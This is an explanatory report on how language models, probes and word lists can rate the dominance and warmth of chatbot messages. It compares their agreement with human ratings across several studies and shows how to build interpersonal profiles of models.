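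For their other small model, the researchers replaced the final layer with a classification head. The final layer of a language model normally gives a probability to every possible next piece of text. A classification head gives values to a fixed set of categories, which here are the possible scores. The researchers froze all the other layers, so training changed only the head, and they went through the data ten times. This model can only output scores, so it can't produce a stray sentence.

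The head can only use what the frozen layers already capture about dominance or warmth. LoRA can change how the layers process a message, so it can learn the task more easily, but it can also more easily learn quirks of the training sentences. LoRA did better on agency, and the head did better on communion.

Standard training for classification heads also ignores the order of the scores. It treats each score as a separate category, so if the right answer is 3, it penalizes a confident 9 as much as a confident 4. A head that outputs one continuous number avoids this problem.

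Both small models are attractive because they need less computing, by up to a factor of 100 in Pielage and colleagues' estimate. This matters in a live chat, where the ratings have to arrive before the reply.

### Sentences by GPT-4.1

GPT-4.1 produced all the training data, in German. It wrote a standard description of each level of an axis, from −5 to 5, and then wrote sentences to match the descriptions. The dataset had 1,210 sentences with labels for both axes, 500 with only an agency label and 500 with only a communion label. Each axis therefore had 1,710 sentences, and the researchers held out a fifth of them for validation.

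GPT-4.1's 1,210 sentences are exactly ten times the 121 possible combinations of 11 agency levels and 11 communion levels, which suggests it wrote ten for each combination, though Pielage and colleagues don't say so. If so, more than a third of the sentences were at level 4 or 5 in either direction on each axis. Real chat between patients and clinic staff is surely much milder, so a model trained on these sentences would predict strong behaviour too often.

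The labels give the levels GPT-4.1 was meant to express, which may differ from how a reader would rate the messages. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) measured this gap in a similar dataset. A language model wrote responses meant to show one end of a trait, and a model judge filtered out those that seemed to fail. Four people then labelled a sample of 100. Among the responses that passed the filter, 79% showed the intended end of the trait, 15% were ambiguous and 6% showed the opposite end. Those labels had only two values, and confusion between neighbouring levels is probably much more common with 11.

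A bigger problem is that GPT-4.1's sentences were too clear. Asked for a very submissive patient, a model might write "I really don't know, please just decide for me", while a real patient might write "Tuesday then." The small model can do well in training by learning that phrases like "decide for me" go with low scores, but "Tuesday then" has no such phrase. The model must still score it, and may rely on something irrelevant, such as its length. The training sentences also lacked a previous turn, and no label meant "cannot tell".

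Validation couldn't reveal this weakness because GPT-4.1 had also generated the validation sentences. Pielage and colleagues kept the version of each model that did best on those sentences, so they selected for recognising dominance as GPT-4.1 portrays it. They saved their 109 more realistic messages for the final test. Even a few dozen extra messages of that kind would have been a better guide during training. For future work, Pielage and colleagues suggest retraining on larger sets of real conversations or translating English datasets into German.

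### Reading a model's activations

Training a new head on a frozen model is similar to a technique called probing. When a language model processes a text, each layer computes a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of the text from these numbers.

*Artificial Impressions* (Deas and McKeown, 2025) used probes to study models' impressions of how warm and competent the writer of a prompt is. It did not measure agency or the chatbot's own manner, but a researcher with access to a model's activations could use the same method to rate any message.

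In the first test, three models read a user's message followed by the question "What is your impression of me?" and chose between "warm" and "cold". All three answered "warm" at least 96% of the time, although about half the messages were meant to be cold. When the question was about "the author of the following text", the models were right 62% to 81% of the time. An automatic rater should therefore receive a message as someone else's text, never as part of its own conversation.

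To train the probes, Deas and McKeown needed messages with known traits. They took 131 adjectives for warmth or coldness and 104 for competence or incompetence, and combined them into descriptions such as "friendly and meticulous". Each model wrote ten messages for every description, 274,830 in total. The researchers then fed the messages back to the model, recorded the activations *h* at each layer, and fitted a probe of the form

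*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Here *w* and *b* are learned numbers, and σ converts the result to a probability. The best probes reached F1 scores of 75 to 90 for warmth and 75 to 85 for competence. F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. Probes on layers around the middle of the models worked best.

Because the models had written their own training messages, Deas and McKeown checked whether people saw the same traits in them. For each model, they drew 81 pairs of messages that differed in warmth and 81 that differed in competence, with the other trait held constant. For example, one message might come from a "friendly and unintelligent" user and the other from an "unapproachable and unintelligent" one. Four annotators chose the warmer or more competent message from each pair. Their choices matched the original traits with a kappa of 0.75 for warmth, 0.60 for competence and 0.68 overall.

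The agreement is good, but the task was easier than rating on the circumplex. The annotators compared two messages written to contrast with each other, whereas a circumplex rater has to place a single message on a scale. All four annotators were also language-technology researchers.

Using such probes for the circumplex would require changing them. A probe trained only on "warm" and "cold" outputs its confidence that a message is warm, so 0.95 means that the message is almost certainly warm, not that it is very warm. The competence adjectives mix words for ability, such as "brilliant" and "unintelligent", with words closer to agency, such as "independent" and "helpless". An agency probe would need messages from "domineering" and "deferential" writers, and a new human check.

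The probes' scores also varied with dialect. Deas and McKeown tested them on pairs of texts with matching content, one in African American Language and one in the English of white Americans. The texts in African American Language scored much lower on competence and slightly lower on warmth. Prompted and fine-tuned raters could have the same bias, and matched pairs can test for it directly.

Other probes measure personality traits rather than how a particular message comes across to a reader. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) had Llama 3.3 70B fill in a Big Five questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, then looked for directions in the activations that tracked the scores. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) used activations to estimate a model's own Big Five traits.

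### Counting words

The simplest automatic rater is a program that counts words from a list. Pietraszkiewicz, Formanowicz and colleagues (2019), in *The big two dictionaries*, made lists for agency and communion and found that the counts corresponded with people's ratings. They then applied the lists to job advertisements and found that those for male-dominated jobs contained more agentic than communal words. Deas and McKeown took their adjectives from lists that Nicolas, Bai and Fiske compiled in *Comprehensive stereotype content dictionaries using a semi-automated method*.

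*Words of Warmth* (Mohammad, 2025) contains ratings of more than 26,000 English words from hundreds of people. Each word has a score from −3 to 3 for trust and another for sociability, and its warmth is whichever of the two is further from zero. For example, "birdbrain" scores −1.71 for sociability and −2.62 for trust, so its warmth is −2.62. The sociability scores suit the communion axis better, because trust covers honesty and morality.

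| Word list | What it measures | Use for the circumplex |
|---|---|---|
| Pietraszkiewicz and colleagues | Agency, communion | Covers both axes by name |
| Nicolas and colleagues | Sociability, morality, ability, agency and others | Sociability fits communion, but the agency words include "motivated" and "anxious" |
| Words of Warmth | Trust, sociability, warmth | Sociability fits communion |
| NRC VAD, an older list with over 20,000 words | Valence, arousal, dominance | Dominance is close to agency, though Mohammad also uses it for competence |

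Word lists are fast, and anyone can see why a text got its score. But two programs using the same list may give different scores. *Towards gender-inclusive job postings* found that different ways of matching and counting the words led to significantly different results.

The main problem with word lists is that they ignore how words fit together. A list would rate "Thank you so much for your kind and thoughtful application, which we won't be reading" as warm because it contains so many warm words. Lists also miss sarcasm ("Great, another delay") and anything that depends on the previous turn. They are worst at measuring agency, which is often expressed through grammar. "Sit down" is an order, but neither word is dominant in itself. Deas and McKeown found a similar limit in classifiers that were given only which words a message contained. These scored nearly 20 points higher on warmth than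 on competence, probably because competence depended more on style.

Word lists can also give misleading scores for technical help, because Mohammad's raters judged many inanimate objects to be moderately unsociable. A friendly explanation of how to connect a printer could score as cold just because it mentions cables. Mohammad advises against drawing conclusions about a single sentence from the scores of its words, so word lists are unsuitable for rating individual messages. They are more useful for comparisons across thousands of messages, such as those between two versions of a chatbot that answered the same questions.

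### A rating sheet for agency

The sheet below is for a prompted model and covers only agency. It borrows several features from the prompts of Ayesh and colleagues, who define one dimension at a time, ask the model to judge a post as an average person would read it, warn it about sarcasm and request a reason before the score. Their scale uses 0 both for neutral posts and for posts where the question doesn't apply, but this sheet separates the two.

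| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Definition | Agency is how far the writer takes the lead or leaves it to the other person. Judge the marked message as an average reader would, and use the previous turn only as context. |
| Ignore | Whether the message is correct, friendly or long. Watch for sarcasm. |
| 0 | Leaves every decision to the other person: "Whatever you think is best. Just tell me what to do." |
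| 5 | Neither leads nor yields: "There are free appointments on Tuesday and Thursday." |
| 10 | Decides for the other person: "You're coming in on Tuesday at nine. I've booked it and arranged your transport." |
| X | Cannot be judged, because nothing shows who is leading: "Thanks!" |
| Answer | One short reason, then a whole number from 0 to 10, or X. |

The example for a score of 10 is polite so that the rater doesn't confuse dominance with rudeness. An axis with two opposite ends needs a midpoint. Whole numbers from 0 to 5 don't have one, although *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) uses that scale because earlier research found that it gave the best agreement between models and people.

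The model scores each message on the sheet six times, always in a new conversation so that it can't see its earlier scores. Three runs list the anchors from 0 to 10 and three from 10 to 0, because *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that the position of a score in the list affected how often models chose it. The final score is the median. If three or more runs return X, the message counts as "cannot be judged".

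Suppose a user asks when a form is due, and the chatbot replies "By Friday at the latest, and bring the original." The three runs that list the anchors in rising order score the reply 6, 7 and 7, and the three that list them in falling order score it 7, 8 and 8. The median is 7, and the one-point gap between the two averages shows that the order mattered. Close agreement among the six runs would show only that the model is consistent, because a model that scores everything two points too high would do so in every run.

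The sheet doesn't name the model that wrote the message, and the researcher deletes phrases such as "As ChatGPT, I". *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of such scoring methods, reports that models favour output from their own family even when the criteria are objective. A model might still recognise a familiar style, so at least one rater should come from a different company than the chatbot.

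Chawla and Dhiman (2026) took similar precautions in *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models*. They altered a single neuron in a small model to make a fictional character more distant, then had three models from different vendors rate the replies, unlabeled and shuffled. All three gave the altered replies higher average scores for distance. A human reviewer also compared pairs of replies without knowing which was which. The reviewer found many of the pairs about the same, but mostly agreed about the direction when they saw a difference.

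## How closely automatic ratings match human ratings

The best automatic raters in the Münster test came within one point of the human score for almost three quarters of the messages, while the worst performed worse than random guessing. Pielage and colleagues had each model score their 109 German reference messages from 0 to 10, then compared those scores with the median human ratings. Accuracy is the share of scores that match the human median exactly, one-off accuracy is the share within one point of it, and mean distance is the average difference from it.

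| Axis | Rater | Accuracy | One-off accuracy | Mean distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Llama 3.3 70B, short prompt | 29.8% | 73.1% | 1.13 |
| Agency | Small Qwen model with LoRA | 25.7% | 62.4% | 1.56 |
| Agency | GPT-4.1 mini, long prompt | 7.3% | 26.6% | 2.61 |
| Agency | GPT-4.1, short prompt | 1.9% | 14.8% | 3.77 |
| Communion | GPT-4.1 mini, long prompt | 29.4% | 73.4% | 1.03 |
| Communion | GPT-4.1, long prompt | 32.1% | 68.8% | 1.09 |
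| Communion | Small Qwen model with classification head | 15.6% | 42.2% | 2.06 |

One-off accuracy is probably the fairest of the three measures, since a human rater could easily have picked the neighbouring score. It doesn't show how large the remaining misses are, but the other two figures do. Llama was the best rater of agency, but it was still clearly wrong on about one message in four. Its results correspond to 31 exact scores, 45 that were one point off and 28 that were further off, by 2.6 points on average.

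A model's agreement with human ratings on one axis did not reliably predict its agreement on the other. With the long prompt, GPT-4.1 matched the human score exactly for 32.1% of messages on communion but only 5.5% on agency. Pielage and colleagues suggest that prompt wording and the German language may have contributed to the low agreement on agency. The language alone can't explain the gap, because GPT-4.1 scored the same German messages on both axes.

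The abstract's claim that the small fine-tuned models are about as precise as the large ones holds for agency, where only Llama beat the LoRA model. But on communion, the better of the two small models had fewer exact matches than every larger model with either prompt.

For their later user study, the researchers chose GPT-4.1 mini with the long prompt on both axes. This was a good choice for communion but an odd one for agency, where its scores differed from human ratings by 2.61 points on average, compared with 1.56 for the much cheaper LoRA model.

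### Three messages

The test can't show whether GPT-4.1 or GPT-4.1 mini is better at rating communion. GPT-4.1 matched the human rating exactly on 35 messages (32.1%) and GPT-4.1 mini on 32 (29.4%). The case most favourable to GPT-4.1 is that it matched on all 32 of those messages plus three more. Even then, all three differences would favour the same model one time in four if the two were equally good. On one-off accuracy, the smaller model leads by 80 messages to 75.

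With 109 messages, a result near 30% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. Differences as large as the one between 73.1% and 14.8% are therefore real, but most of the close rankings could change with another sample.

The percentages also appear to leave out answers that contained no usable number. Llama gave no usable agency score for 4.6% of the messages, or 5 of 109. Its accuracy of 29.81% matches 31 out of 104, and no whole number out of 109 gives that figure. Counting the five missing scores as misses lowers its accuracy to 28.4% and its one-off accuracy to 69.7%. The difference is small for Llama, but the original small Qwen model with the long prompt returned no usable communion score for 26 messages. Missing scores should count as misses because a live system needs a score for every message.

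### Longer prompts

On agency, six of the seven prompted models had fewer exact matches with the long prompt than with the short one. Llama dropped from 29.8% to 13.0%, and Mistral Small from 16.0% to 3.7%. Only GPT-4.1 improved, from 1.9% to 5.5%.

On communion, the long prompt reduced the mean distance for all seven models, though the change was tiny for the original Qwen model. Exact matches increased for five of the seven, including GPT-4.1, whose rate rose from 16.5% to 32.1%.

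The examples in the long prompts may explain the difference. If giving a 10 to a fairly mild order raises the agency scores of ordinary messages, it would increase the error of models that already scored agency too high and reduce the error of models that scored it too low. On communion, higher scores for curt messages may have brought the models' ratings closer to people's. Pielage and colleagues could test both explanations by checking whether each model's scores were too high or too low, but they report only the size of the errors.

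### Offset and ranking

When GPT-4.1 scored 108 messages on agency with the short prompt, it matched the human score exactly on two of them. Picking a whole number from 0 to 10 at random would match 9.1% of the time, whatever the human scores are, or on about ten messages. Random guessing would produce two or fewer matches only about once in 400 tries, so GPT-4.1's scores differed systematically from the human ones.

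A systematic offset is the simplest explanation. In this invented example, three people rate five messages, with median scores of 5, 6, 4, 7 and 5, and two automatic raters score the same messages.

| | Scores | Exact matches | Mean distance | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5, 6, 4, 7, 5 | | | |
| Rater A | 8, 9, 7, 10, 8 | 0 of 5 | 3.0 | 1.00 |
| Rater B | 5, 5, 6, 5, 5 | 2 of 5 | 1.0 | −0.69 |

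B does much better than A on the measures in the Münster test, even though A's scores would match the human ratings perfectly if 3 were subtracted from each. B's scores stay near the middle of the scale, and the one message it rated as dominant is the one people rated most submissive, so no correction can fix its scores.

Squaring the misses before averaging them makes it possible to separate the causes exactly:

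mean squared error = (*m* − *h*)² + (*s*ₘ − *s*ₕ)² + 2*s*ₘ*s*ₕ(1 − *r*)

Here *m* and *h* are the average scores from the model and from people, *s*ₘ and *s*ₕ are the standard deviations of those scores, and *r* is the correlation between them. The first term is the offset. The second is large when the model's scores are spread much more or much less widely than people's. The third grows as the model and people disagree more about which messages score higher. Rater A's error is 9, all of it from the offset. Rater B's error is 1.80, of which 0.04 comes from the offset, 0.38 from using too little of the scale, and 1.38 from disagreement about the messages.

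Pielage and colleagues' figures don't allow this calculation, but they are consistent with a large offset. If GPT-4.1's agency scores were all shifted by about 3.7 points in one direction, with normally distributed errors of about 2.1 points around that shift, its accuracy would be 4%, its one-off accuracy 14% and its mean distance 3.77, compared with the reported 1.9%, 14.8% and 3.77. Without the shift, the same random errors would give roughly 19%, 53% and 1.68, somewhat worse than the LoRA model.

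The results fit a shift, but they would also fit if GPT-4.1 had given very high or very low scores to messages that people rated near the middle. Reading the scale backwards can't be the whole explanation, because every error would then be an even number of points, and 14 of GPT-4.1's scores were off by exactly one.

The LoRA model learned dominance from GPT-4.1's sentences, and its ratings were within one point of human ratings for 62.4% of messages, compared with 14.8% or 24.8% for GPT-4.1 itself, depending on the prompt. GPT-4.1 may therefore recognize dominance reasonably well but be poor at choosing a number for it. But the LoRA model could also have done well by staying near the middle of the scale whenever it was uncertain, as rater B did.

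An offset in a rater's scores cancels out when the rater compares two chatbots, provided that it is the same for both, but it shifts a message's position on the circumplex. For example, a message that people score 5 for agency and 9 for communion is purely warm, at 0 degrees. If a rater scores its agency 3 points higher, the message moves to 37 degrees, which is in the next octant.

Anyone with a few dozen human-rated messages can estimate the average offset between model and human ratings, subtract it, and test the corrected scores on other messages. With 40 messages and random errors of about 2 points, the estimate is accurate to about 0.6 points either way. The correction fails near the ends of the scale. If a model gives a 10 to everything that people score 7 or higher, subtracting 3 turns all those scores into 7 and doesn't recover the differences between the messages.

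### Figures missing from the Münster results

Pielage and colleagues don't report correlations between the models' scores and the human scores, or the average signed error, so readers can't tell whether the models score messages consistently too high or too low, or rank them in a different order than people do. They also don't report confidence intervals.

The reported results also don't include a comparison with a constant guess, which could score well because most messages between patients and clinic staff are probably moderate. If the human medians for agency were 5 for 30 messages, 4 or 6 for 40, 3 or 7 for 26, 2 or 8 for 10, and 1 or 9 for the last 3, a program that always answered 5 would have an accuracy of 27.5%, a one-off accuracy of 64.2% and a mean distance of 1.23. It would beat the LoRA model on all three measures and come close to Llama. The real medians may be more spread out,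 which would make the models' results more impressive. A count of how many messages received each median would show whether they are.

The most useful missing comparison is between the model and an individual human rater. The existing ratings are enough to test each of the three raters against the average of the other two, and the model against the same average. Llama's 73.1% is about as good as can be expected if raters typically fall within one point of that average 75% of the time, but not if they do so 90% of the time.

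### Sorting groups of texts

Another language model's answers matched those of experts much more closely, on an easier test. *PsychAdapter* is an add-on that makes small language models generate text to match a score on each of the Big Five traits, where 0 is average and 3 or −3 is extreme. To check the results, two personality psychologists read groups of five texts that the model had written with one trait set to low, neutral or high, and decided which group was which. They did this ten times for each trait.

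The experts were right 87.3% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. When every text began with "I like to", they were right 91.0% of the time. Across both versions of the task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 93.5% of the time and the experts 89.2%. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that treats confusing low with neutral as a smaller disagreement than confusing low with high, was 0.81 between Claude and the experts and 0.76 among the experts.

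These figures concern the Big Five, so they aren't evidence about agency and communion. The task also avoids most of the difficulties of rating a chatbot message. The rater has five texts in which to find a clue, and the trait levels are three standard deviations apart. The topic of the texts often reveals the trait. With extraversion set high, the model writes about liking to "party and drink with my friends", and with extraversion set low, it writes about liking to read. By contrast, a chatbot's reply about a rental deposit has the same topic whether it is bossy or meek.

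This test is also unlikely to reveal an offset. The scoring rule gives a full point for three correct groups and a third of a point for one, but lists no score for two. That makes sense if raters use each label once, because they then can't get exactly two right. In that case, a rater who overestimated the extraversion of every text would still sort the three groups correctly.

Accuracy fell when the levels were closer together. When Claude labelled groups of ten texts, it was right 98.7% of the time with three levels and no opening phrase, and 73.0% of the time with five levels. The Münster raters scored one message at a time on 11 levels.

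The researchers also looked at cases where both experts disagreed with Claude. One pattern was that Claude seemed not to count a liking for solitary activities as a sign of introversion.

### The circumplex texts and their formula

*PsychAdapter* also generated texts for positions around the circumplex. The researchers chose a level of warmth and dominance for each position, converted these into extraversion and agreeableness, and had the model complete "I like to". They present the texts as examples in a figure and write that the texts conform to theory. They report no ratings of these texts and leave testing combined traits to later work.

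The printed conversion looks wrong. With α = 22.5 degrees, it is

extraversion = cos α · warmth − sin α · dominance

agreeableness = sin α · warmth + cos α · dominance

For someone who is very dominant and neither warm nor cold (a dominance of 3 and a warmth of 0), it gives an extraversion of −1.15 and an agreeableness of 2.77, which would make a domineering person slightly shy and extremely agreeable.

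Circumplex research suggests the opposite. *The Effects of Partner Extraversion and Agreeableness on Trust* (Stavrova et al., 2022) links extraversion with agency and agreeableness with warmth, which is the usual pairing. Markey and Markey's angles for the two traits also imply that a purely dominant person should be above average in extraversion and below average in agreeableness.

Swapping the two labels on the left of the equations solves the problem.

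| Position | Printed formula | With the labels swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance 3, warmth 0 | Extraversion −1.15, agreeableness 2.77 | Extraversion 2.77, agreeableness −1.15 |
| Dominance 0, warmth 3 | Extraversion 2.77, agreeableness 1.15 | Extraversion 1.15, agreeableness 2.77 |

The preprint of *PsychAdapter* contains the same equations, so the apparent mistake didn't arise in typesetting the journal article. The researchers may still have used the correct formula in their code and only written it down wrong. Their statement that the texts fit the theory is some reason to think so. The code is public, and running the conversion with a dominance of 3 and a warmth of 0 would show which formula it uses.

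If the code does contain the printed formula, the texts labelled dominant came from settings for a quiet, kind person, and nobody noticed. A blind test would have caught the error, because raters who didn't know the intended positions would have placed those texts away from the dominant part of the circle. Until someone has checked, the circumplex texts shouldn't be used as training data or as a reference for an automatic rater.

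### Therapy transcripts

Chen, Swartz and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments*, tested language models on transcripts of real therapy sessions, which are closer to chatbot conversations. The models rated the therapist's empathy, the rapport between therapist and client, and the client's self-disclosure and emotions. Three or six trained students rated a sample of the same material. Agreement between the models and the students ranged from an ICC of 0.60 to 0.81.

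| What they rated | Students with each other (ICC) | Model with students (ICC) | Model with students (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapport | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Client's self-disclosure | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Client's enjoyment | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Therapist's emotional reaction | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The ICCs somewhat overstate the agreement because they describe the average of several sets of scores, not a single set. If the average combines two sets, the model's and the students', the Spearman-Brown formula turns the 0.81 for rapport into about 0.68 for a single set, which matches the correlation Chen and colleagues report. Across all the measures, the correlations ranged from 0.53 to 0.81. The model's ICC for rapport is higher than the students' own, but the two figures average different sets of scores, so the difference doesn't show that the model judged rapport better.

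The study measured neither agency nor communion, and none of its measures is close to agency. The closest to communion is the therapist's emotional reaction, which covers expressions of warmth, compassion and concern. It had the lowest ICC of all the measures, and the students also agreed least about it.

Several design choices probably helped the models match human ratings. The empathy prompts describe what each score means. For example, a "strong" emotional reaction names a feeling, while a "weak" one only hints at it. When rating empathy and self-disclosure, the models saw two earlier turns and had to give a short reason, citing specific parts of the text, before choosing a score. When rating emotions, they saw five earlier turns. The researchers averaged three separate runs for each utterance. While refining the prompts, they found that simpler definitions reduced noise more than longer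 ones.

The choice of test material may also have helped. Chen and colleagues picked utterances so that every label was well represented, which raises the ICC. The same models would probably score lower on ordinary therapy talk, where most utterances show little emotion.

### Thirty-four models and social attraction

The highest agreement comes from a study in which the models used the scale differently from people. In *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?*, Mahmud, Ullah and colleagues (2026) had 34 models read 12 descriptions of fictional students and rate how much each seemed like someone to befriend. They designed four students to be attractive, four to be mixed and four to be unattractive.

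The models ranked the students' likeability in nearly the same order, with an average rank correlation of 0.95 between pairs of models. But their ratings differed in level and spread. On a scale from 1 to 7, the models' average ratings ranged from 3.87 to 5.09, and their standard deviations ranged from 1.10 to 2.41. Two models with similar rankings might therefore rarely give a student the same rating.

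Models can agree with each other but not with people, since they may share the same mistakes. Mahmud and colleagues compared 14 models with 198 people on six shortened profiles. The average ratings from models and people correlated at about 0.98, both with the original names and pronouns and with the genders swapped.

That figure comes from only six profiles in three very different groups. A rater who can tell a warm, considerate person from a contemptuous one will get a high correlation almost automatically. Finer judgments were less reliable. For example, people preferred Theo, who is limited in emotional warmth and not always available, to Priya, but the models preferred Priya.

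The models also exaggerated the difference between attractive and unattractive profiles. With the original names, they rated the attractive profiles 0.49 points higher than people did and the unattractive ones 0.49 points lower. People's averages for the two groups were 2.97 points apart, and the models' were about 3.95 apart, a third more. Subtracting a constant can't fix this error, because the high scores are too high and the low scores are too low. On the circumplex, stretching both axes equally around the midpoint would overstate a message's distance from the centre without changing its angle, so a mildly bossy reply would look like a very bossy one.

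### Why the other studies found better agreement

| Study | What the rater reads | Human reference | Would a constant offset lower the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pielage and colleagues | One message | Median of three people | Yes |
| *PsychAdapter* | Five texts from each level | The level set for the text, and two experts | No |
| Chen and colleagues | An utterance with earlier turns, or a longer segment | Three or six trained students | Yes for the ICC, no for the correlation |
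| Mahmud and colleagues | A profile written to show certain traits | About 100 people per profile | No for the correlation |

The agreement measure, shown in the last column, is probably the main reason the Münster results look so poor. An offset between automatic and human ratings greatly reduces the number of exact matches, but it doesn't affect the measures used in the two studies with the highest agreement. Mahmud and colleagues' results would also have looked much less impressive if they had counted exact matches between single models and single people.

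The reliability of the human reference also differs greatly. In Mahmud and colleagues' study, the ICC for individual raters was only 0.56 for the original profiles, a little below the figure for agency in Münster, but the average of 97 raters had a reliability of 0.99. A perfect rater could therefore reach a correlation of almost 1 with that average, while the limit for the Münster medians is between 0.73 and 0.88. Hiring 100 raters for every message is hardly practical, but ten would already improve reliability a good deal.

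The tests also differed in their material. Mahmud and colleagues wrote their profiles to display particular traits, and *PsychAdapter* generated its texts at extreme settings. The Münster test deliberately included short, realistic messages, some of which may not have had a clear position on either axis. It is the most realistic of the four tests for rating chat, so its low figures shouldn't be explained away entirely.

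A study could test how much each difference matters by changing one at a time on the same messages. The easiest step is to compute correlations and average errors from the scores that Pielage and colleagues already have. If GPT-4.1's agency scores correlate at 0.7 with the human medians, the problem is mostly how it uses the scale, which could be corrected, but a correlation of 0.2 would be too low for any correction to fix.

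### Newer models

No one seems to have published a test of how well models newer than GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025, match human ratings on the circumplex. The Münster figures are therefore for models well over a year old.

Chen and colleagues' therapy study, which ran the same prompts on six models, gives some idea of what to expect. The oldest model, GPT-4o-mini, had an average ICC of 0.71, while GPT-5.5 reached 0.79 and Gemini 3.5 Flash 0.80. The gains were largest where GPT-4o-mini was weak. For anxiety, the ICC rose from 0.47 to 0.75 with Gemini 3.5 Flash. But on rapport, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.70, below GPT-4o-mini's 0.81.

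Newer models would probably also do better on agency and communion, especially with messages whose tone is hard to read. They are less certain to lose their offsets, because "very dominant" doesn't specify how bossy a message has to be to deserve a 10, so even a more capable model would have to guess, as a person would.

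## From message scores to a profile of a model

A model's interpersonal profile is the average position and spread of its messages on the circumplex across a stated set of situations. The messages need to be chosen carefully, because a profile describes only the kinds of conversation that went into it. The message scores below list agency first, then communion. Both run from −5 to 5, with the scale's midpoint already subtracted.

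### Choosing the situations

Suppose model A scores 4 for communion when it comforts someone and 1 when it corrects code, while model B scores 2 at both. If the test messages are split evenly between the two tasks, A averages 2.5 and is rated warmer than B. If nine in ten are about code, A averages 1.3 and is rated colder. Both results are correct for their own mix of messages, so a published profile needs to state the mix.

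One workable plan is to combine each of four kinds of request (for facts, advice, comfort or a decision) with each of four kinds of user behavior, one from each quadrant of the circle. Three examples of each combination make 48 situations. Every model should get the same situations and the same system prompt. Logs from the companies' own apps are a poor basis for comparison because their users may differ. For example, one app may be used mostly by programmers and another mostly by people seeking companionship.

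Later turns are harder to match because a real user's second message depends on the model's first reply. Writing the user's messages in advance keeps the conversations comparable, but some messages will refer to things the model never wrote.

Each model should respond to every situation more than once, each time in a new conversation. Raters shouldn't know which model wrote a reply, because someone who has heard that an assistant is friendly may read friendliness into its text. Shuffling the replies from all the models together also helps, because a rater who gets stricter over an afternoon then affects every model about equally.

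### The mean and the spread

Suppose a model's replies in four situations score (2, 4), (0, 4), (−2, 4) and (4, −1). Each axis has its own average:

mean agency = (2 + 0 − 2 + 4) / 4 = 1

mean communion = (4 + 4 + 4 − 1) / 4 = 2.75

The mean position is (1, 2.75), which is about 2.9 from the centre and 20 degrees from the communion axis, on the dominant side. On average, this model is warm and takes the lead a little.

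A steadier model that scored (1, 2.75) every time would have the same mean, but users would notice the difference at once. The steady model is friendly and leads slightly in every reply. The variable model writes only one reply like that (2, 4). In another reply it leaves the decision to the user (−2, 4), and in another it gives a rather cold order (4, −1).

The models differ in their standard deviations, which are 2.6 for agency and 2.5 for communion in the variable model and zero for both in the steady one. The variable model's two scores also correlate at −.77, because its most dominant reply is its coldest. Four messages are far too few to establish such a pattern, but it would be worth reporting in a larger sample. A plot of all the messages would show it better than any single number.

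### Averaging angles

The four messages have angles of about 27, 0, 333 and 104 degrees. Their ordinary average is 116 degrees, in the cold-dominant quadrant, although three of the four messages are very warm. The average is wrong because it treats 333 degrees as far from 0, when the two are only 27 degrees apart on the circle.

The usual remedy is to turn each angle θ into a point on a circle of radius 1 and average the points:

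*C* = mean of cos θ, *S* = mean of sin θ

The mean direction is the angle of the point (*C*, *S*), with *C* on the horizontal axis. *Women are Warmer but No Less Assertive than Men* used this method to summarise groups of Facebook topics. The distance of the averaged point from the centre, √(*C*² + *S*²), measures how closely the angles agree. *One Direction?* (2018), a tutorial on circular data, calls it the mean resultant length. It is 1 if all the angles are equal and close to 0 if they are widely scattered. For the four messages, the mean direction is 21 degrees and the mean resultant length is 0.68.

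This method counts every message equally, however weak its scores are. A nearly neutral message at (0.1, −0.1) has an angle of 135 degrees and shifts the mean direction towards cold dominance as much as an openly contemptuous order would. Averaging the scores first and then calculating one angle avoids this, so it suits profiles better.

A mean near the centre has an unreliable angle, just as a single message near the centre does. An error of 0.3 at right angles to the profile's direction changes the angle by 6 degrees when the profile's length is 2.9, but by 31 degrees when it is 0.5. Very different models can also have means near the centre. A model that writes only neutral messages and one that gives orders half the time and grovels the other half both have a mean of about (0, 0), so the spread of their scores is needed to distinguish them.

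### From eight octants to two axes

Some rating methods give a score for each of the eight octants instead of the two axes. Markey and Markey give the standard formulas for combining them:

dominance = 0.3 × Σ *z*ᵢ sin θᵢ

warmth = 0.3 × Σ *z*ᵢ cos θᵢ

Here θᵢ is the angle of an octant's centre and *z*ᵢ is its standardised score, meaning the number of standard deviations above or below the average of a comparison group. Dominance is agency and warmth is communion. *IPIP IPC J* (2024), a scoring sheet for a Japanese version of their questionnaire, writes the sums out in full:

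dominance = 0.3 × [(PA − HI) + 0.707 × (NO + BC − FG − JK)]

warmth = 0.3 × [(LM − DE) + 0.707 × (NO − BC − FG + JK)]

The octants on an axis count fully towards that axis and not at all towards the other. The diagonal octants count 0.707 towards each, because 0.707 is both the sine and the cosine of 45 degrees. The factor of 0.3 only sets the unit and doesn't affect the angle.

The table applies the formulas to one invented rating of a chatbot. The averages and standard deviations come from the 501 adults who rated themselves on a scale from 1 to 5 in Markey and Markey's study.

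| Octant | Example phrase | Adults' average | Standard deviation | Chatbot | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PA | Do most of the talking | 2.21 | 0.77 | 2.75 | 0.70 |
| BC | Contradict others | 2.09 | 0.73 | 1.25 | −1.15 |
| DE | Am not interested in other people's problems | 2.24 | 0.69 | 1.50 | −1.07 |
| FG | Have little to say | 2.81 | 0.80 | 2.00 | −1.01 |
| HI | Let others finish what they are saying | 3.19 | 0.70 | 3.00 | −0.27 |
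| JK | Take things as they come | 3.80 | 0.57 | 4.00 | 0.35 |
| LM | Reassure others | 3.92 | 0.57 | 4.75 | 1.46 |
| NO | Start conversations | 3.17 | 0.77 | 3.75 | 0.75 |

The result is a dominance of 0.35 and a warmth of 1.45, at an angle of about 13 degrees.

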